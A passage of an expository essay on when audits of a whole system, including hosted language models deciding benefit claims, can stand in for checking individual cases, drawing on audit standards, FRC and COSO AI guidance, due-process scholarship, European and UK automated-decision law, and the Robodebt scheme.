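If the report covers January to September and the client's financial year ends on 31 December, the last three months of the year are not covered. The auditor checks whether the report covers the payroll application the client uses, and whether the tested controls relate to the client's own. The report may state that the contractor's controls work only if clients do certain things themselves, such as promptly reporting who has left the company. If the client forgets, the contractor may pay a former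 employee, so the auditor has to check what the client does. The auditor also asks about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence.

That leaves October to December, so the auditor asks the client's managers whether they know of any changes at the contractor since September. Signs of change include new contacts there, reports in a different format, contract changes, and processing errors. The auditor then decides whether more evidence is needed, which is more likely if the gap is long, the service is important, or changes or errors have come to light. The auditor might ask the service auditor to do further work, visit the contractor, or test the client's own checks on the contractor, such as recalculating selected payslips.

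The auditor's opinion on the client's internal controls should not refer to the service auditor's report, however much the auditor relies on it. The client's auditor is responsible for the opinion, and leaving out the reference avoids suggesting to readers that someone else vouches for part of it.

A benefits office that uses a supplier's AI system has the same gap. A report on the system up to September is weak evidence about December's decisions if the supplier installed a new model in November. The report's scope may be a bigger problem, because it could show that the supplier controls access and keeps backups but not whether the system decides benefit claims correctly. The office can deal with both problems by re-deciding a sample of December's claims.

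### Which conditions does a hosted language model fail?

Benchmarking suits an interest calculation partly because a few well-chosen tests cover many cases. An auditor might test one ordinary loan, one that began in the middle of a month and one that the borrower repaid early. If the program handles a £200,000 loan correctly, it will almost certainly handle a £210,000 loan of the same type correctly, because it uses the same formula for both.

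A language model that reads payslips has no such formula for a tester to inspect. Reading one payslip correctly doesn't show that it will read a similar one correctly, so the baseline has to be an error rate measured on a sample. The model may also give different answers to the same question on different runs, as GPT-4o did in Yorke's experiment.

A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and the customer sends it files over the internet. This makes benchmarking harder still:

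| Condition for benchmarking | Interest program on the bank's computers | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|
| The control works consistently | The same inputs give the same result | Answers may vary between runs |
| The control matches an identifiable program | The auditor can name the program | Results depend on the model, its instructions, its settings and any documents it looks up |
| Changes are few | The bank decides when to make them | The supplier may make them |
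| The auditor can verify that nothing has changed | Change records and compilation dates | Mostly the supplier's word |
| General IT controls work | The auditor can test them | Many belong to the supplier |
| Related data are intact | The auditor can compare the table with approved rates | The customer can check its own instructions and documents, but not the training data |

The PCAOB's point about purchased software doesn't carry over to hosted models. When a program is installed on the bank's computers, a vendor that keeps its source code secret also stops the bank's staff from altering it. Customers can't alter or inspect a hosted model either, but the supplier can replace it overnight. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, which helps, but customers still have to trust the supplier and find a replacement when it withdraws the version.

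An office that runs a fixed copy of a model on its own computers can meet more of the conditions. It can compare the model file's digital fingerprint with the one from the last test. A match is better evidence that the file is unchanged than a compilation date, because any alteration would almost certainly change the fingerprint. The office can also use change control for the instructions and settings. It could then keep relying on the error rate measured in the test, as long as the new files it processes resemble those in the test. Unlike the bank's auditor, it still couldn't conclude from a few correct answers that the model would handle every case of the same type correctly.

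### The FRC's guidance on AI tools

Auditors now use language models in their own work as well as examining those of their clients. In March 2026 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published advice for the technical teams that develop such tools at audit firms. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. It describes four ways to reduce the risk of relying on a faulty output:

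- designing the system to suit its intended use
- certifying it, which includes testing
- training staff and setting rules for how they use it
- having people review its outputs or oversee it as it works

The FRC lets firms use more of one safeguard and less of another. If a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it, a lighter review may be appropriate. If staff write their own instructions for the tool, central testing provides less assurance because testers cannot try every instruction someone might write, so a more thorough review may be necessary.

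Suppose a tool that summarises documents leaves out 5 of every 100 matters an auditor ought to know about. If the auditor also reads the documents and spots four of the five, only one goes unnoticed. If nobody reads the documents, the tool can leave out no more than one in 100 for the same result. The FRC likewise accepts that how many errors a firm can tolerate in testing depends on how much people will later review, but it leaves the numerical pass mark to the firm's professional judgement. A firm could abuse this freedom by looking at the test results first and then deciding that they were good enough.

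A firm certifies a tool for a particular use. A model certified for summarising contracts would need a separate certification for estimating bad debts, although some of the same tests might count towards both. The firm examines the tool's inputs, design and outputs. It usually cannot obtain a language model's training data, and may be unable to inspect the model's internal logic. The FRC does not rule out the model for that reason, but the firm may have to rely more on output tests. Those tests can cover ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses, along with a diverse range of other cases because it is hard to predict where an opaque model will do badly.

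The guidance gives five reasons why a firm might re-certify a tool:

- An update to a component or input has materially altered the tool's performance.
- The firm wants to use it for something materially different.
- Problems with its performance have appeared.
- Auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies have changed in a relevant way.
- A certain amount of time has passed.

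This list covers more than changes to the program, so it suits AI better than a simple check of compilation dates. But a firm cannot know whether an update has materially altered performance until it tests the updated tool, so it needs a quicker routine test to decide whether the full one is necessary. It could run the same few hundred cases after every update and re-certify the tool if the results changed by more than a margin chosen in advance. The FRC also recommends version control and continued monitoring of a tool's outputs, which could reveal changes the supplier had not announced.

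### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC illustrates its advice with an imaginary firm that uses a language model to summarise the minutes of a company's board meetings. Auditors read minutes to learn about the company and look for signs of risk, such as a lawsuit or trouble with a lender. The tool divides the minutes into labelled sections, summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all the meetings, and combines the results. Every statement in the summary must cite the section it came from, which makes invented statements less likely and easier to spot.

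The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries, and improves the tool's instructions when it finds problems. Staff have to use these instructions instead of writing their own. The tool helps the auditor decide what to concentrate on, but the auditor still reads the minutes to check that the summary is accurate and complete.

The imaginary firm considered a more complex tool that might have let auditors skip reading the minutes. It was very unsure whether current models could consistently produce good enough summaries, and decided that having someone read the minutes was a more efficient way to get the confidence it needed. A benefits office has much less to gain from a summary tool that still requires someone to read the originals, because reading every file alongside its summary would take as many hours as reviewing every case.

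The FRC's other example is closer to bulk sign-off. A company may have thousands of sales contracts, and its auditor can test only some of them. In the example, a language model reads every contract and extracts terms that suggest a risk of misstated revenue, such as refunds or contingent payments. Software turns these into a risk score, and the auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. Nobody checks the tool's classifications contract by contract. The auditor considers whether the selection as a whole fits what they know about the company, and the tool flags cases where it is uncertain.

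When no one checks the tool's individual decisions, the firm relies on certification tests to indicate how the tool will perform in real audits. It tests the extraction and evaluation steps separately, then the whole tool. The test contracts include some with many risk indicators, some with few, and some with deliberately ambiguous terms. To set the threshold, the firm considers how well the tool finds risky contracts, how thoroughly auditors will test the contracts it selects, and what other checks they will do on revenue.

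The tool can still miss a risky contract. The FRC's hypothetical firm trains auditors to watch for signs, as they test the selected contracts, that the others are riskier than expected. That is weak protection against an error in a contract that nobody opens. Testing a random sample of the low-scoring contracts as well would give a direct estimate of how often the tool misses a risky one.

A wrong answer also has different consequences here, because the tool only determines where auditors look, whereas the benefits system can stop a household's income. If the tool wrongly gives a contract a high score, the auditor does some unnecessary work. If it wrongly gives one a low score, other audit work may still find the error. The contract example therefore supports using an AI system to choose which files people examine without checking each choice, but gives much less support to letting one decide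 cases without review.

The FRC has itself published AI output without checking it. The web version of its guidance has a warning that an AI tool converted it from the original PDF and that no person verified the result. The FRC tells readers not to treat the web version as authoritative and refers them to the PDF. This is reasonable for a convenience copy because anyone who needs certainty can consult the original, but a benefits claimant has no verified version of her letter to consult.

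### Treating outputs as claims

In February 2026, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published separate advice for companies on controlling their own use of generative AI. COSO is a group of five accounting, finance and audit associations, and many companies use its framework for internal control. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) starts from the premise that generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong. It therefore recommends that companies treat its outputs as claims that need validation, with more human checking where the risk is greater.

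This would rule out bulk sign-off if it applied to every output separately, but COSO also accepts validation of the system as a whole. Its methods include testing on known cases, reviewing a sample, comparing several models, monitoring for unusual results, and getting an independent assessment. In one example, a system that reconciles accounts posts an entry automatically if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people have to approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of entries afterwards.

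COSO distinguishes relying on AI from merely using it. A manager relies on AI when they approve accounting entries based only on its output. The company should then keep a record of the instructions, settings and model version, explain how it chose any samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If someone instead repeats the AI's work on all or a sample of the items and documents the review, COSO calls this non-reliance and accepts that less evidence may be enough.

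That distinction overstates what sampling achieves. If the benefits office re-decides 400 of its 50,000 files, the official can compare the AI's decision with a human one only in those 400. The letters for the other 49,600 depend entirely on the AI, however well the office documents its sample. Under COSO's definition, the whole exercise could still count as non-reliance. An office following the guidance should treat it as reliance and keep the fuller records.

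Generative AI also makes it harder to tell when a control has failed. If a conventional program miscalculates interest on one ordinary loan, the auditor has good reason to suspect the program. But one wrong answer from a language model might be within the error rate that the company accepted when it approved the system. COSO suggests that companies may increasingly set tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy, bias and data leakage, instead of using a single pass-or-fail test. For the benefits office, that could mean one limit for wrongful stops and another for wrongful renewals.

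A model can become unsuitable even if it has not changed. COSO describes an accounting team whose system estimated unpaid expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system did not detect the change and recorded no expense for the months without a bill. Staff caught the omission by comparing the month's figures with what they expected. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a manager's review of the system's logic. As with the negative amounts in AS 2201, checking for changes to the software would not have found the problem.

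COSO suggests that companies either require suppliers to notify them of changes or verify the changes independently. In another of its cases, a supplier's update to text-recognition software made a contract-reading tool less accurate. Quarterly monitoring revealed the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. That would not have helped with decisions the company had already made using the faulty results, so a quarterly check would be far too slow for an office that sends letters every month.

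### Do audits measure performance or paperwork?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can reassure people without showing whether an organisation does its work well. As auditing spread through British public life, auditors often could not judge the work of teachers or doctors directly, so they examined each organisation's systems for controlling quality. An organisation could respond by producing the right documents without changing its work, or by making the work easier to audit, whether or not that improved it.

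Benchmarking looks vulnerable to this criticism. After the baseline test, the auditor examines change logs, access rights and compilation dates, but does not recheck the interest calculations themselves. A benefits office could similarly collect a certificate, a complete change log and a signed approval every month without anyone re-deciding any files. Its records would show that staff had followed the procedure, but not how many households had wrongly lost their benefits.

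Inspections of audit firms give Power some support. In 2012 the PCAOB reported on 309 audits of both accounts and internal controls from its 2010 inspections. In 46 of them, or 15 per cent, the firm had not obtained enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. In 39 of those 46, it also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. In a follow-up warning to auditors in 2013, the PCAOB said that a signature on a review is little or no evidence that the review was effective.

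More recent inspections have also found serious gaps. PCAOB staff reported that firms had not obtained enough evidence for at least one of their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these percentages are not estimates for all audits. They also do not show how many companies' accounts were wrong, since accounts can be correct even if the auditor did too little work. Inspectors mostly examine what auditors did and recorded, so inspection can itself have the weakness Power described.

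A better test is whether companies' reports on controls disclosed weaknesses when the accounts were wrong. In "How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?" (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. They found that only a minority had acknowledged the weaknesses while the errors were occurring, which is close to what Power would expect. But Rice and Weber deliberately chose companies whose accounts had contained errors, so their results cannot show how often controls prevented errors elsewhere.

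Defenders of control audits can reply that poor auditing is a reason to audit better, and that the standards already require more than paperwork. AS 2201 requires a direct test of the control to establish the baseline, as well as substantive work on the accounts every year. Some evidence also suggests that control audits are useful. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that companies exempt from having an auditor examine their controls generally corrected their accounts at a higher rate than non-exempt companies. The exempt companies were smaller, which may explain some of the difference.

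This reply is convincing only if somebody keeps measuring results. The FRC reviewed how the six largest UK audit firms certified automated tools, including AI, and reported in June 2025 that the firms had procedures for approving the tools but generally did not formally monitor their effect on audit quality. A firm could measure this effect by reserving some tasks for staff to do without the tool, as a benefits office can with claims.

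## When do public authorities accept checks on the system in place of checks on each case?

Public authorities have relied on checks of the whole system for decades, and lawyers have argued for about as long over what such checks can replace. When a benefits office makes 50,000 decisions, the law still entitles each claimant to the right answer in her own case. This differs from a company audit, where the auditor gives one opinion on the accounts and small errors can stand if they don't affect the overall picture.

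### Hearings or quality control?

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. The recipient could give evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, and the decision-maker had to give reasons. The administrative law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in "The Management Side of Due Process" (1974) that such rights would do little for most claimants. He thought an agency could protect them better by measuring the quality of its decisions and correcting the causes of error.

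Mashaw made a similar argument to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for the same body, returned to it. Mashaw had called appeals "mysteriously selective", and the report explains that whether people appeal can depend on money or access to a lawyer. A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the agency may not learn anything from it. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that its judges' decisions were repeatedly sent back for much the same reasons.

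Suppose the benefits system misreads one large employer's payslips and wrongly stops 40 households' benefits. If two households appeal and win, the other 38 remain without the money. Staff who re-decide 300 of the month's 1,500 decisions to stop benefits would expect to find about eight of the 40, enough to notice the employer's name and search for the rest. Most of the households would then get their benefits back without having to complain.

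Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, asked how much it was worth spending to check decisions. An American disability claim was then worth about $30,000 on average, and deciding one cost less than $500. If better procedures got one more claim in 100 right, they would avoid an average of $300 of error per claim, which seemed to justify spending 60 per cent more. Mashaw distrusted this calculation because the $30,000 stays with taxpayers when an agency wrongly refuses a claim. The loss therefore depends on how much more good the money would have done the claimant than it does taxpayers. He expected this difference to be large for someone with a severe disability and small for someone close to the legal threshold, so he concluded that it made sense to concentrate on clear errors.

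That helps an office decide what to check first, but it is harsh on people near the threshold. Someone who barely qualifies still loses the whole payment if the office gets her case wrong, and she may have no other income.

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), Mashaw compared three ideas of what makes a disability decision just. In the first, professionals such as doctors work out what the claimant needs. In the second, an independent judge listens to the claimant and decides what she deserves. In the third, which Mashaw called bureaucratic rationality and mainly defended, an organisation applies the law to everyone as accurately as it can at a reasonable cost, and managers supervise the people doing it. Critics accused him of retreating from the rights that claimants had only recently won.

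### What a low error rate leaves out

Telling a claimant that 98 per cent of an office's decisions are right does not explain why her benefit stopped. Suppose two offices each decide 50,000 claims. The first makes 500 mistakes but gives no reasons and hears no appeals. The second makes 1,000 mistakes, explains every decision, and corrects half of its mistakes when claimants object. Both leave 500 mistakes uncorrected, but only the second lets claimants see the reasons for a decision and challenge them. People who think claimants are owed reasons and a hearing would prefer the second office even if it left 600 mistakes uncorrected.

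Mashaw's own writing illustrates their point. He was worried that some disability judges granted far more claims than others, and considered requiring every judge to grant about 35 per cent. This would have nearly eliminated the differences between judges, and any audit of consistency would have given excellent results. He rejected the idea because claimants would have had to compete with one another for a benefit that the law promises to everyone who qualifies. He also thought that hearings by independent judges served mainly to make the outcome of close cases acceptable, since either answer might be defensible.

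Reasons also help people find errors in decisions. If the office tells a claimant that it counted wages from two employers in March, she can see that one set of wages belongs to her brother. If it tells her only that she no longer qualifies, she has nothing to correct. Even an office that cares only about accuracy therefore has to give reasons if it wants appeals to uncover its errors.

The Supreme Court moved towards weighing costs and benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which held that the government could stop disability payments before holding a hearing, so long as one was available afterwards. Courts now consider what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much extra safeguards would help, and the government's interests, including cost. Ho, Marcus and Ray read this as a test of the system's overall accuracy, not of accuracy in each case.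 In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw criticised the test for focusing on technique rather than on which values due process is meant to protect.

More recent writers mostly want checks on both individual cases and the system. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, proposed quality control to partly replace adversarial protections that automation makes ineffective. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), in *The New Due Process*, point out that in most civil cases in American state courts, a bank, landlord, government agency or similar institution, nearly always with a lawyer, now faces an individual who has no lawyer. The individual has a right to be heard but often cannot use it. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer would keep the hearing, have judges draw out the relevant facts, and make courts responsible for monitoring and reducing errors across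 all their cases.

Proposals to check the system instead of each case find support in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a case about a father jailed for not paying child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a free lawyer, but that the state still had to provide substitute safeguards, such as finding out whether he could afford to pay. These proposals depend on quality control that finds and reduces errors, and an agency cannot assume that it will.

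### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from American veterans who dispute decisions about their benefits, mostly disability benefits. In 1998 it set up a quality review programme of the general kind Mashaw had recommended. Staff lawyers read a random selection of judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

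The lawyers read a random selection of drafts, which made it possible to test the programme, since reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been about equally good before review. If review removed errors, veterans should have appealed less often against the reviewed decisions, or the court above the Board should have sent fewer of them back. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, in which the Board had selected 5 to 10 per cent of drafts for review. They found no appreciable effect on either measure.

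This comparison could not show whether the prospect of review made judges more careful with every draft, because reviewed and unreviewed decisions would then have improved together. But later figures give little sign of a general improvement. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) that the court sent back about 80 per cent of the appealed decisions over three fiscal years.

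The Board nevertheless told Congress for more than a decade that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that when veterans appealed against decisions the review team had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them.

The review team had read the decisions that the court sent back and found nothing wrong with them, so it was plainly using a more lenient standard than the court. SIEPR reports that the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way. Both figures could still be true in principle. If eight veterans in every 100 appealed and the court sent back six of those cases, the other 94 decisions might all be sound. The court also often sent cases back because the Board's explanations were inadequate, which doesn't necessarily mean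 that the Board had wrongly refused a benefit.

The choice of standard had affected the Board's score before. In 2001 the Board reported 87 per cent accuracy, but GAO calculated that leaving out formatting errors would have raised this to 92 per cent. That change would have been reasonable if the aim was to measure legal errors, but it shows that an agency can raise its score without changing how it decides cases.

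Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Every error the lawyers recorded made the Board look worse, and its performance figures affected its funding. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, said the Board was using some of its best lawyers to produce "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors.

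A benefits office that audits its own AI system would have the same conflict of interest. It would want to report a low error rate, and its auditors would know that. The office can reduce the problem by letting an outside body define what counts as an error, and by comparing the audit's results with the outcomes of appeals.

The audit also needs checking. In its 2023 review, GAO could not verify the Board's accuracy rate for two of four fiscal years, partly because the Board had lost data. GovForum's *VA OIG* reports an estimate by the department's inspector general that 9,900 of 28,400 quality reviews of initial decisions on veterans' claims, or 35 per cent, missed errors that reviewers should have found. A second reviewer checked the errors that the first had reported, which could remove false alarms but was poor at finding errors the first had missed.

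### When a human decision counts as automated

European data-protection law focuses on the individual decision rather than the system's error rate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. Stopping a household's benefit clearly has a legal effect, so the benefits office needs to know whether Article 22 still applies to the batch once the official has signed it.

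The benefits official's one click on 50,000 decisions probably doesn't count as human involvement under Article 22. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid the article by fabricating such involvement. The person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The official has the authority to hold the batch but has considered no data about any particular family.

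In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not be responsible for the refusal.

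By the same reasoning, the recommendation from a benefits supplier's system might count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. To know whether they examine the file first, one would have to look at how they review cases in practice.

American courts have given more weight to a formal human decision. In 2013, Eric Loomis was convicted in Wisconsin of two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and a judge sentenced him partly on the basis of COMPAS risk scores. The software was a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how the scores were calculated. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It relied on system-level evidence from outside studies of the tool's statistical accuracy, and on the fact that the judge had used the scores to support the conclusion, not to determine it.

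*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) objects that a judge cannot give a prediction the right weight without knowing the reasons for it. If COMPAS has already taken account of a defendant's poor job prospects, as it may, a judge who lengthens the sentence because the defendant is unemployed might count the same fact twice. The chapter also questions whether human discretion reliably improves predictions. In a 1943 study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared a formula using only students' high-school rank and aptitude-test score with the judgement of college counsellors, who had much more information about the 162 new students. The formula was slightly better at predicting their grades. The chapter concludes that the important safeguard is deciding whether a tool is fit to use at all, because adding a person at the end cannot fix a bad tool.

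### Automation with conditions in Germany, Finland and France

Because Article 22 lets national law authorise automated decisions, EU countries can write their own rules for when checks on the system are enough. Germany has done this in detail for tax. Since 2017, section 155(4) of its Fiscal Code has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by computer unless something about a case calls for an official. Section 88(5) sets minimum conditions for the software that decides which returns need a closer look:

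- It must select a sufficient number of cases at random for officials to examine in full.
- Officials must examine the matters that it flags.
- Officials must be able to choose other cases for full examination themselves.
- The authority must regularly review whether the system is meeting its aims.

This is close to good statistical practice, because the random cases can show what the flags miss. But the Code does not specify how many cases are "sufficient", and a sample of 300 with no errors would still be consistent with about 10,000 wrong assessments in a million. The Code also forbids publishing details of the system if that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. This makes cheating harder, but outsiders cannot easily tell how good the checks are.

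A taxpayer can get a person to look at her return by writing in a text field for unusual circumstances, and she can object to the assessment afterwards. A parallel rule, section 31a of Book X of the German Social Code, is more relevant to the benefits office. It requires an authority using automation to take account of important facts that a person supplies and the automated procedure would miss.

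German law gives people a weaker right to reasons. Section 121 of the Fiscal Code normally requires a written decision to include reasons where they are needed to understand it, but makes an exception for decisions produced in large numbers or by automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for reasons. This exception may be harmless when a tax assessment follows the taxpayer's own figures. It would be a poor model for stopping a benefit, because the claimant may not know which fact the system relied on.

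Finland legislated after its Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration had been making automated decisions without an adequate legal basis. Amendments in force since May 2023 allow automated decisions only where a case needs no individual discretion or an official has already exercised it. The decisions must follow rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law. An authority must document these rules, test the process, monitor its quality and correct errors. It must make a formal deployment decision before using the process, so somebody has to take responsibility for the process as a whole.

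That decision resembles the official's approval of a system, but in Finland it applies to a system whose rules people can read. A system trained on data could still read a payslip or suggest which file to examine, but it could not supply the rule for who qualifies, however low its measured error rate. A person who receives an automated decision must also normally be able to ask for a free review, which the authority may not automate.

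The French Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, addressed learning systems in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. It held that an authority must control an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to her. An authority therefore cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

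The last condition excludes a model that keeps learning from live cases without anyone approving the changes. A model that an office trains, tests and then freezes is not obviously self-revising, so the ban may not apply to it. The duty to explain still does, and the office may have trouble meeting it with a learned model, even one that is 99 per cent accurate. Under French regulations, a person may ask how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where they came from, what parameters it applied and how these were weighted in her case, and what operations it carried out.

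| | What may decide without an official | Checks on the system | Protection for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (tax) | Software, unless the case calls for an official | Random full checks, official review of flagged matters, regular review | A text field that brings in an official; a right to object |
| Finland | Rules that people wrote in advance, where no individual discretion is needed | Documentation, testing, quality control, formal deployment decision | Notice of automation; usually a free review by a person |
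| France | An algorithm that the authority controls and can explain | Control and validation of changes | An explanation of how it applied to her; an appeal that an algorithm alone cannot decide |

All three countries accept that nobody will check most decisions beforehand, and they differ mainly in what they require in return. Germany relies heavily on sampling, Finland on readable rules and France on explanation. None lets an authority justify automation by its error rate alone.

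### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions on behalf of the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for its operation. That wording makes the officer responsible for the system without requiring them to read each case.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement and what does not.

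Organisations have more freedom to automate significant decisions than they had under the old article, though tight restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information. In return, they must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These protections apply around or after the time of the decision, and do not require someone to read every file before the decision is sent.

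The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that human reviewers should not apply a system's recommendations routinely. They should weigh each recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it. The official's bulk sign-off falls well short of this. An office following the guidance should therefore treat the whole batch as automated and provide the legal safeguards. If it claimed instead that the official's signature was meaningful involvement, it might deny claimants the rights that could reveal its errors.

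Benefit files often mention illness or disability, so the stricter rules for sensitive data may apply to much of the batch. The office needs either a lawful basis for automation or enough staff to review the cases properly. Having the official take longer to approve each case is not enough without a proper review.

### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties concerning the system itself. It classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The duties for such uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

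Article 14 will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

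These articles require that people be able to intervene in benefit decisions, but not that someone review each one. Article 14 does require case-by-case checking when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features. At least two competent people must normally confirm the identification separately before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This suggests that the legislators deliberately chose not to require such checks for benefits.

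An organisation that complies with the AI Act must still comply with the GDPR. The benefits office might satisfy Article 26 of the AI Act by appointing a trained overseer who watches error rates and can stop the system. Its decisions could still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and it would then need a national law or another exception to allow them.

Explaining a decision to the person affected remains a separate requirement. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Court of Justice had already interpreted the GDPR in a similar way in February 2025, after an Austrian woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles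 actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

### Who sets the pass mark?

Yorke, who found in an experiment that equally accurate set-ups disagreed about individual cases, also analysed 19 UK and 18 EU documents on public bodies' use of AI. According to both sets, organisations should test systems before use, monitor them, retest them after changes, and have people review outputs where the stakes are high. Organisations are mostly left to choose the reference standard, the measure and the pass mark.

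The AI Act requires suppliers to set suitable measures and thresholds in advance but doesn't specify the numbers. A UK government testing framework gives the example of reviewers finding more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. That standard could be fine for a tool that drafts replies for staff to edit, but if the benefits office adopted it for live decisions, up to 10,000 unacceptable letters could go out each month.

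Guidance from UK public audit bodies recommends giving a system the same instruction several times to see whether its answer changes. It does not say how much variation is acceptable, or what an office should do when the system gives different answers about the same claimant. Some of the documents discussed in this section are legislation, and others are only advice.

An outsider does not always check the work either. The AI Act lets suppliers of benefit systems assess their own compliance. A public body that builds a system on a model it bought may count as the supplier, and would then be assessing its own work, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did. Yorke accepts that different tasks need different standards, but wants organisations to justify their choices and to report changing answers, shared errors and any cases they left out of a test. The analysis covers what the documents set out,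 not what public bodies do.

Courts could press agencies to choose demanding tests. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American judges defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Each agency would keep a dossier on the system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. One audit could support many decisions, so oversight would take fewer resources than examining each decision from scratch.

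In the veterans' case, a court that deferred to the Board's reported accuracy of 94 per cent would have been relying on a lenient definition of error. Judges would need to ask who set the standard and whether anyone outside the agency could repeat the audit. Ho and Marcus argue in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that agencies should disclose enough about their quality programmes for judges, policymakers and the public to verify them.

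### Robodebt and the unlawful rule

An independent and repeatable audit can still use the wrong rule. From 2015, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. Its software, which applied a fixed rule rather than one learned from data, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person gave no other evidence, the software could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

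Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system would calculate that she had failed to report A$13,000 of income while on benefits. But the law based her entitlement on what she actually earned in each fortnight, and she had reported that correctly.

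If auditors had recalculated 300 such debts using the averaging rule, they might have found no errors and reported an error rate below about 1 per cent. Comparing even a few debts with people's payslips would have revealed the problem. The reference standard for a public decision therefore has to come from the law and the facts of the case, and someone with legal expertise has to approve it before anyone counts errors.

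The royal commission that investigated Robodebt found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it continued the scheme and failed to apply his rulings to everyone else. Individual hearings had found an error that could not be found by checking whether the system followed its own rule.

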